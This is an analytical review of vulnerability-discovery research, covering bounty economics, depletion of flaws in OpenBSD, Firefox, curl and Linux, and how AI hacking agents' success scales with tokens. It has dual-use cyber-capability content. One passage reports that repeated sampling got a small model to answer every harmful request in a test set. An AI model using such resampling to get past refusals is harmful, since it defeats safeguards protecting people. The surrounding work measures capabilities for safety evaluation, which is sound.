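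Many researchers may also have left while they could still find bugs. A researcher's total reward from one programme rose as k^1.40, too slowly to offset the falling frequency of finds. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get the expected payoff, which fell as k^−0.45. Across all programmes, the payoff calculated this way rose as k^0.19, so switching programmes made financial sense. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

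It is also unclear how many bugs the most productive researchers found. The paper's text gives an upper limit of about 40 rewarded bugs per researcher in one programme, but a figure caption gives about 400. If the correct figure is 40, it may not be a real limit. Maillart and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of finds per researcher. If that law held from the first find onwards, only about one researcher in 400 would exceed 40 finds, so a small group might include nobody who did.

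Since the rate of discovery after a programme's launch falls as about t^−0.4, the cumulative total grows as t^0.6, and a programme's second year would add about half as many bugs as its first. The plot in the paper gives an exponent of −0.34 instead, which would make the second year slightly more productive than this estimate. Individual programmes varied widely. Twitter's programme received bugs at an almost constant rate, and the busiest period for VKontakte, a social network, came months after its launch.

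### Whether higher pay buys more finds

Maillart and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish whether higher payments attract more reports. Programmes that paid more per bug received more reports each month, even after the researchers controlled for the popularity of the organisation's website, but those programmes may also differ in other ways, such as having more valuable products or more staff to handle reports. The relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for all fixed differences between programmes. However, they treated each programme's average payment as constant over time, so this control also removed the differences in average payment.

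There are weak signs that pay draws researchers away from other programmes. When the average bounty at newly launched programmes was $100 higher, existing programmes each received about three fewer reports that month, but this was marginally significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the others. A programme could therefore find more bugs by raising its payments, even if bugs were no easier to find and total hours worked across all programmes stayed the same. Maillart and colleagues add that higher pay would have no effect on someone who has reached the limit of their ability, so it would have to attract different people.

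Andy Ozment suggested a payment scheme in 2004 that allows for the rising difficulty of finding bugs. The reward starts low and increases steadily, and only the first person to report the bug receives it. Researchers who wait for a higher reward risk losing it to someone else. In principle, the reward at the time of each report would give a rough measure of how much work it takes to find the next bug. But the starting reward and the rate of increase are hard to set, because nobody knows beforehand how much work a bug will take or how many people are competing for it.

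### One long search or several different ones

Suppose a person finds a particular flaw at a rate λ, which varies between people. The probability that a randomly chosen person misses the flaw after working for T hours is the average of e^(−λT). If n randomly chosen people work for T/n hours each, the probability that they all miss it is the average of e^(−λT/n), raised to the power n. The second probability is never higher than the first, and the two are equal only if everyone has the same rate. So if people need no time to get started, dividing a fixed number of hours among more people never reduces the chance of finding the flaw.

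The learning phase in the intrusion experiments suggests that most people need time to get started. The table gives the chance of finding a particular flaw in 60 hours of work. It assumes that only a third of people can find the flaw, at an average rate of once in 10 hours. In the last column, each person first spends 8 hours learning the system.

| People | Hours each | Chance with no learning time | Chance with 8 hours of learning each |
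|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 30 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 64% | 55% |
| 6 | 10 | 76% | 31% |

One person gains almost nothing from working beyond 30 hours, because anyone who can find the flaw has probably found it by then and the rest never will. Six people do best if they can start immediately, but if each first needs 8 hours to learn, they spend most of their time preparing and do worse than one person.

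The best way to divide the search depends on the flaw. If everyone could find it equally well, adding people would bring no benefit and would waste time on learning. A long search also has an advantage when each step depends on the one before, as with the coverage-guided fuzzers that performed poorly without sharing their saved inputs.

People can also share what they learn. Nosco and colleagues recommend that less experienced searchers write down how they got each program running and where they got stuck, so that the experts who follow don't have to repeat that work. If notes like these cut the learning time in the example from 8 hours to 2, six people would have a 70% chance of finding the flaw, again the best of the four arrangements. That assumes the notes don't also lead everyone to try the same ideas.

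## Does a heavily searched program run out of vulnerabilities?

For decades, people have searched some programs for vulnerabilities, using fuzzers, hired testers, bounty hunters and now AI models. If vulnerabilities run out anywhere, they should run out in these programs. Their public records cover far more searching than any experiment, but nobody controlled or measured the effort, and developers kept changing the programs.

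### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the question became part of a dispute over whether the US government should disclose the vulnerabilities it discovers or keep them for its own attacks. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the choice depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of them and may disable a weapon another country already holds. Two countries will mostly find different vulnerabilities if there are plenty of them, so fixing a few will hardly slow the next attacker.

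In a speech quoted in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), the security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and publish them all. Geer said that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of 6,000 has no detectable effect, so the plan can only work if the supply is limited. He believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough", but added that code written by machines might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

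Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. He therefore favoured disclosing almost all vulnerabilities. In terms of the mixture formula, searchers may have found nearly all of a program's flaws with high discovery rates but very few of a much larger number with low rates. The unfound flaws would then be sparse in the first group and dense in the second.

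Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argued that intensive research can make vulnerabilities sparse in a particular project, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but that there is an enormous amount of other code, which changes quickly and brings new flaws.

Spring (2023) argued in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do, so no tool can list every vulnerability in every program. But the theorem doesn't give the number of flaws in any one program or how long a searcher will take to find the next, so those have to be estimated from data.

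### Two tests on public records

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He first counted the vulnerabilities reported in four operating systems in each quarter after release, up to May 2003. A straight line fitted to the quarterly counts should slope downwards if vulnerabilities are running out.

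| System | Released | Vulnerabilities | Change in the quarterly count, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of the slopes was statistically significant. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared in released software. Of the four groups, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery from the data, and that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities might not be worth the effort.

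These results are weaker evidence for a constant rate than they look. The fitted line for Red Hat falls steeply, from about 8 vulnerabilities a quarter to fewer than 2 in under three years, but the quarterly counts are so small and irregular that the test could not distinguish this decline from chance. When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities, the fitted curve implied that half of any batch would be found in about 2.8 years. He thought this estimate was too fast, because recently released programs cannot yet have any old vulnerabilities to report.

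Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data on a single system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. For each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched old versions of the source code to find when the flaw first appeared. They could then separate the 87 flaws that were already in the first version they studied from those that developers added later. Without this separation, new flaws can hide the depletion of old ones.

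People reported 58 original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second half (the comparison leaves out one of the 87). The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A trend test showed a statistically significant decline only after six years of data, which helps explain why Rescorla's shorter records showed so little evidence of one. The decline was also slow. At least 2.6 years passed before people had reported half of the original flaws, and after 7.5 years at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged from the first version.

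Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. Its estimated rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. They also report the model's estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 flaws. That estimate is hard to accept because a logarithmic curve never levels off at a final total. Extending the same curve for another 7.5 years gives about 50 more finds, more than the number supposedly left.

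In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested applying removal-capture, a method from wildlife biology, to the OpenBSD record. A biologist catches n₁ frogs in a pond, removes them, and catches n₂ in a second hunt of the same length. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, the pond originally held n₁²/(n₁ − n₂) frogs. The OpenBSD counts of 58 and 28 give about 112 original flaws, so 26 would remain. The true number is probably higher, since the first search tends to remove the flaws that are easiest to find.

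### The missing measure of effort

Both tests plotted vulnerability discoveries against dates. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that the reports don't show how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. Some of the decline in OpenBSD discoveries could therefore reflect fading interest in its old code. Bounty-programme reports, which also decline in number after launch, have the same weakness.

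*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that OpenSSL's monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016, after the project's security crisis, and that developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The study concludes that a low vulnerability count may simply mean nobody has looked very hard. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling number of fixes could therefore mean fewer flaws to fix or fewer people fixing them.

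In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They traced 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox to the releases that introduced them. Known vulnerabilities per million lines of code fell over time in both projects. The rate in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend, so the improvement came mainly from repairing old code.

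Part of this decline is an artefact of how little time recent releases have had to accumulate reports. A release from 2019 had only about a year, while a tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities survived for more than seven years. Shi and colleagues note that the true figures for the last few releases may be higher. A large test of this possibility for Firefox came in 2026.

### What AI tools found in 2026

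In early 2026 Mozilla began using Anthropic's models to search Firefox's code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 vulnerabilities in one evaluation, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150. That is apparently more than a normal year's worth, since Firefox averaged about 180 a year in the period Shi and colleagues studied, though the counting rules may differ.

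Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite". Its engineers had seen no kind of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't, and no vulnerability that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They argue that Firefox's modular design, which was meant to let people reason about the code, limits how obscure its flaws can be.

This is a reasonable argument against an endless supply of ever stranger flaws, but it doesn't show how many ordinary ones are left. The removal formula gives a meaningless negative total when the first search finds 22 flaws and the second finds 271, because the second search used a much better model and perhaps more effort. Repeating that search with the same model and effort, after the 271 fixes, would be much more informative.

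The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar record. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman of the CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for each release. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 CVEs each. The count jumped to about 1,000 for version 7.0 and passed 1,500 for version 7.2, and in September 2026 TechSpot expected that version 7.3 might exceed 2,000. AI tools caught most of the recent flaws, but the great majority are low-priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel's 40 million lines of code.

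curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, is far smaller, at about 176,000 lines. Before May 2026, AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. A scan with Mythos then reported five vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, observed that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find.

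Yet by late May, halfway to its next release, curl had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Security reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024. Stenberg expected 30 published vulnerabilities before the middle of the year and at least twice as many by the end, compared with 188 in the project's history up to April. The Mythos scan had made it look as if curl had few vulnerabilities left, but outside researchers, most of them also using AI, were still finding many.

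According to the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the reports had not slowed down by October, but new findings tended to be less serious. As of May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The dangerous flaws may therefore be running out before the minor ones, as one would expect if searchers have always looked hardest for dangerous flaws.

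### Testing depletion by age

*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, April 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a project is running out of bugs. If tools can find almost every bug, the old ones will soon be gone and only recently introduced ones will be left. The age of newly reported vulnerabilities should then fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should also fall. Neither had started to fall in curl's data, so Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, while noting that a single project is weak evidence.

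A surge of interest is less likely to distort a measure based on the age of flaws than a simple count. If twice as many people search in the same way, they will find more flaws, but the mix of old and new won't necessarily change much.

The test reacts slowly, however, because Stenberg plotted the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities curl had published. If the next 30 were all brand new, they would bring the total to 218 and lower the average age by only 14%. Plotting the ages of each year's finds separately would show a change much sooner.

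A better tool can also raise the average age of newly found flaws at first, even as the supply of old flaws is shrinking fastest. This happens when it reaches code that earlier tools handled badly and finds flaws that have been there for many years. The number of fixes can also rise at first, and Stenberg wondered whether it might go up before it goes down. The April results are good evidence that curl hadn't yet run out of old flaws, but they don't show how many remained.

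### Whether a decline is coming

Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group made the most specific forecast of a decline. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he guessed that well-resourced projects could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. He also warned that a project with no vulnerabilities left probably couldn't know that it had none, and that most projects lack the money or motivation for such a thorough search.

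If flaws vary in difficulty as widely as in the earlier example of 1,000 bugs, the last part of that reduction takes a great deal of searching. In that example, a million inputs found 65% of the bugs, and reaching 95% took about a thousand times as many inputs. More searching with the same tool is unlikely to achieve the full reduction, but a tool that makes hard flaws much easier to find might.

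Tony Anscombe, in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), describes how vulnerability discoveries might peak. AI might eventually work through all old software, while developers use the same tools to check new code before releasing it. After that, only better models would find anything new. Anscombe admits this may be misplaced optimism.

The same article contains good evidence that the tools can still improve. A team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models, compared with 479 reported for Mythos. The team attributed the gap to the workflows built around Mythos. It found about 600 flaws after adding similar workflows to three GPT models, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. At that point the team could no longer report flaws as fast as it found them.

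AI may also add flaws. Mozilla warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs might then grow as fast as the ability to find them. Stenberg expects the wave of reports to slow eventually, and mentions a suggestion that it will level off within a few years, as fuzzing has. That seems plausible for old code in projects that can keep up with the fixes, but the counts up to October 2026 don't show when it will happen.

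### A saturated tool and an empty pool

Three things make all these series hard to interpret. First, developers keep adding flaws, both in new features and in fixes. Suppose they add ten vulnerabilities a year and a tool finds each one within a month. The tool will keep finding ten a year indefinitely, although the program usually contains only about one. Geer suggested that a steady stream of patches might mean that flaws are too dense for patching to deplete, but a program with few flaws at any one time would produce the same stream if developers kept adding new ones.

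Changes in reporting habits and differences in counting rules also distort discovery curves. During 2025, curl's security reports more than doubled in frequency, largely because people were submitting worthless AI-generated ones, and the project closed its bug bounty in February 2026. A plot of the 2025 reports would have shown a surge in discovery that did not happen. WeLiveSecurity counts 571 CVEs in Microsoft's June 2026 patches, but only 208 were Microsoft's own. Ozment and Schechter's record of OpenBSD vulnerabilities is probably missing the easiest finds, because developers had repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them before the record begins.

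Each tool has its own discovery curve. Suppose a program has 500 flaws and a tool can recognise 100 of them. After it has found 95, its curve will be almost flat, and an estimator like Chao's, applied to its finds, would correctly indicate that few remain for that tool. A new tool that can recognise 300, including the first 100, still has 205 to find, so the count will climb steeply again. The first tool's flat curve showed that it had found nearly all the flaws it could recognise, but gave no information about the other 400.

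A steep rise in discoveries is just as ambiguous, because it can precede either a rapid decline or a long run of similar counts. If a new tool finds half of the remaining flaws in each release, a program with 300 flaws will yield 150, then 75, then about 38. If the tool finds only 0.5% of them each time, a program with 30,000 flaws will also yield 150 in the first release, but about 149 in the next.

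A reasoning model working on a fixed task avoids the first difficulty, because nobody adds or repairs loopholes while it works. But if the model stops finding new unintended strategies as its reasoning gets longer, it may have exhausted only the ones it can find. A later model, or the same model with better software around it, may still find more.

### What duplicate reports can measure

When several people report the same flaw, the overlap is evidence of how many flaws are left. Schneier's argument implies that independent searchers will often find the same flaws if vulnerabilities are sparse and seldom if they are dense. The two-searcher method used earlier for code reviewers estimates the total number of flaws as n₁·n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each searcher finds and m is the number both find.

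If one searcher finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 70 distinct flaws, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. If only 2 were the same, the estimate would be 1,000. Small overlaps make the result unreliable, so Geer recommends (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 99 for an overlap of 20 but only 696 for an overlap of 2.

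Geer proposed commissioning at least three independent penetration tests of the same target for this purpose, and knew of nobody who had applied the method to undiscovered vulnerabilities. The closest evidence comes from secret stockpiles. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes a study in which outsiders had found about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year, and 40% over the 14 years of data. If outsiders searched independently, they found roughly 6% of all flaws of that kind each year. The true share could be higher if they used different techniques or looked at different programs.

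In 2026 curl began to receive many duplicate vulnerability reports, often nearly identical in their details. Stenberg attributes this to more than one person running the same tools. These people aren't searching independently, so an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities that assumes they are will be too low.

For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws. In a single run, an AI tool has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 60. Two people who each run it once will find about 39 flaws each and share about 33, which gives an estimated total of 47. Together they have found about 45, so the estimate implies that one or two remain, when the real number is about 55. If the two lists are identical, the formula always implies that nothing is left.

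Quick repairs cause the opposite error. Nobody can find a flaw in the current version once developers have fixed it, so a project that repairs flaws faster will receive fewer duplicate reports even if just as many flaws remain. To avoid this error, the searchers need to examine the same frozen version of the code.

Duplicates from a single tool are still a fair guide to how much more that tool will find. Estimating the total number of vulnerabilities requires searchers that work differently, such as a fuzzer, an AI model and a human reviewer. Because they may specialise in different flaws, their findings may overlap too little, which would make the estimate too high. If they still keep finding the same vulnerabilities, that is much stronger evidence that the program is running out of them than any number of matching reports from one model.

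## How does the success of AI hacking agents grow with tokens?

Unlike public vulnerability records, tests of AI hacking agents include a measure of effort, because the software that runs the agents counts every token. Many of these tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Evaluators can run the same agent on the same task several times and record how many tokens it used before finding the flag.

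### Success and the token budget

In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes two experiments with unusually long runs on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read at once, AISI's software condensed it so that the agent could continue.

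In AISI's tests, agents' success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that might have a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

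These totals are much larger than the number of tokens spent on reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later analysis by AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent normally rereads its record at every step, so if the record is 100,000 tokens long, 50 million tokens cover only about 500 steps.

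Models released before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets. AISI says that these earlier models tended to level off quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the oldest from April 2025, were still gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached the limit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models from every release period it examined plateaued, with later models doing so at larger budgets.

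AISI also tests agents on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its average was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

A flat curve can also mean that the test has become too easy. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each, so more tokens could not have raised its score.

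### What each success costs

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as the token limit increased. AISI explains that very short runs hardly ever succeed, while very long ones mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it cannot solve.

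Suppose that no run succeeds in its first million tokens, that each doubling of the token limit after that adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, and that runs stop when they succeed.

| Token limit per run | Runs that succeed | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 6% | 25 million |
| 3 million | 16% | 18 million |
| 8 million | 30% | 22 million |
| 32 million | 50% | 41 million |

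A limit of about 3 million tokens uses the fewest tokens per success, but it misses two thirds of the successes that a limit of 32 million would bring. A rise in tokens per success therefore doesn't show that the agent has run out of further successes.

The initial fall in tokens used per success in AISI's data suggests that agents have to do a certain amount of work before success becomes likely, although some of that work may just be reading the task. If every token had the same chance of bringing success, tokens used per success would be the same at every token limit, because successes would grow in proportion to the tokens used. A mix of easy and hard tasks would make the figure rise from the start, since agents would solve the easy ones first.

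In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the rising part of the curve on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 76.1% of them with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The average cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, which works out to about $4.60 for each of the roughly four additional challenges.

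### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person needs, across 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, the researchers took the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. This minimum rose with human time roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0.

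If the exponent gives tokens as a function of human time, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. But AISI's round figures rise faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies time by 60 and tokens by at least about 100. The figures fit better if the exponent gives human time as a function of tokens, in which case doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by 2 to 2.7.

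Another result in the same post suggests the same. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours, so it became only 7 times as long with 20 times as many tokens. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, where the fitted trend in task length over the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

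### Where extra tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside hacking. They allowed many answers per run and compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own, larger limit. Because the budgets differ so much, the gain per doubling of the budget is the fairer comparison.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
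|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain is small only because the budget grew by less than half a doubling, so it isn't evidence that performance is nearly saturated. AISI's July post reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench was flat because all six models levelled off within the typical budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

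AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The models answering HealthBench questions had no tools and nothing to test their advice against.

McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by telling the model, in half of the runs, whether each answer it submitted was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised success by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically significant difference. That makes sense for TerminalBench, where agents can already run their commands and see the results, but the same reasoning doesn't explain the HealthBench result.

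The scoring complicates the comparison because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Some of the gain without feedback therefore came from having more guesses. The plateaus also depend partly on a stopping rule, which ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, long before they had used all their tokens.

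A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows the effect of feedback more directly. Claude Sonnet 4 tried fifteen hard programming tasks, either in independent attempts or in a loop where it revised its code in response to feedback. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. The loop is worth using only when there are enough tokens for several rounds.

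Feedback doesn't guarantee steady gains, though. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other AI models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. That is compatible with logarithmic growth, since the second half of any budget is only one doubling. Harder tasks are a clearer exception, because the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

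Kassianik and colleagues found a similar limit in defensive work, where agents search a company's logs to reconstruct an attack. Doubling the spending limit raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Success depended more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of reasoning.

### Rare success on repeated tries

Repeated attempts can produce a logarithmic curve. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula applies to several fuzzing machines looking for one particular bug.

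*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) made this kind of repetition a research topic. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. The 2024 paper also gives a more exact fitted formula, in which the negative logarithm of that share falls as a power law, ak^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. Once most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved.

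Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is puzzling, because the chance that every attempt fails on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to get commercial models to answer.

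The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty, because the share still unsolved after many attempts depends on how many problems have a very small p, the chance of success on a single attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). With that density, halving a small p divides the number of problems below it by 2^b, and doubling the number of attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor. If b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

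The argument is the same as the one for the bug discovery curve, with problems in place of bugs and p in place of the bug's rate. A b close to zero corresponds to the even spread of rates that makes the total grow logarithmically. The curve bends once the attempts reach the hardest problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which answered every harmful request within the budget of repeated attempts. Its curve fell faster than any power law.

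They also used the theory for forecasting. In simulated data, fitting the distribution of p and then calculating the curve from it recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

### A minimum amount of serial work

A logarithmic curve can also arise without repetition. Suppose each task needs a certain number of tokens of connected work, and an agent always fails with fewer and always succeeds with more. If the tasks' requirements are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, each doubling of the token budget lets the agent solve the same number of additional tasks.

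Two results support the idea that a task needs a minimum number of tokens. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the best possible plan, so a 100-step plan would take about 4,700. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), success was near zero when the token limit was below the length a solution needed, rose sharply around that length and then levelled off.

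On this account, the aggregate curve depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. Adding many day-long tasks to a test would make the curve steeper at high budgets even if the model stayed the same. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly distinguishes spending more on a given task, relative to what a person would cost, from spending more because the tasks have become larger.

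AISI's link between human time and the fewest tokens needed could reflect a true minimum, but luck could produce a similar pattern. If the chance of success per token were constant, the fastest of 50 runs would use, on average, a fiftieth as many tokens as the average run, and that number would still be higher for harder tasks. As evaluators added runs, the lowest token count would keep falling if it came from luck, but would stay about the same if there were a true minimum.

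The curve for a single task is a better test. If every token has the same chance of bringing success, the probability of success rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in tokens, as it does for a single bug in fuzzing. If the task needs a roughly fixed amount of work, the rise is much steeper. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to succeed, measured on a logarithmic scale, varied little between runs on the same task. They concluded that lengthening a run works differently from repeating it.

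### One long run or many short ones

An experiment can distinguish the two mechanisms by comparing one long run with many short runs that use the same total number of tokens. The table shows what would happen on three invented tasks.

| Task | One run of 10 million tokens | Ten runs of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each million tokens has a 10% chance of success | 65% | 65% |
| Success takes 8 million tokens of connected work | 100% | 0% |
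| 30% of runs choose the right approach and succeed within a million tokens; the others never do | 30% | 97% |

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs to compare ten short runs with one long run. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 28 points. At smaller budgets, the long run did better. The short runs overtook it at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks that require many steps in a working environment therefore seem to need a minimum amount of serial work, after which starting again helps more than continuing.

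Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the largest budget. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for competitive programming also did better, at every budget compared, when it repeatedly checked and revised one solution than when it generated many. Combining the two methods worked best.

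*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) followed four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems that have no known best solution. It rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in effort, because if one attempt competes with ten others, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the ten.

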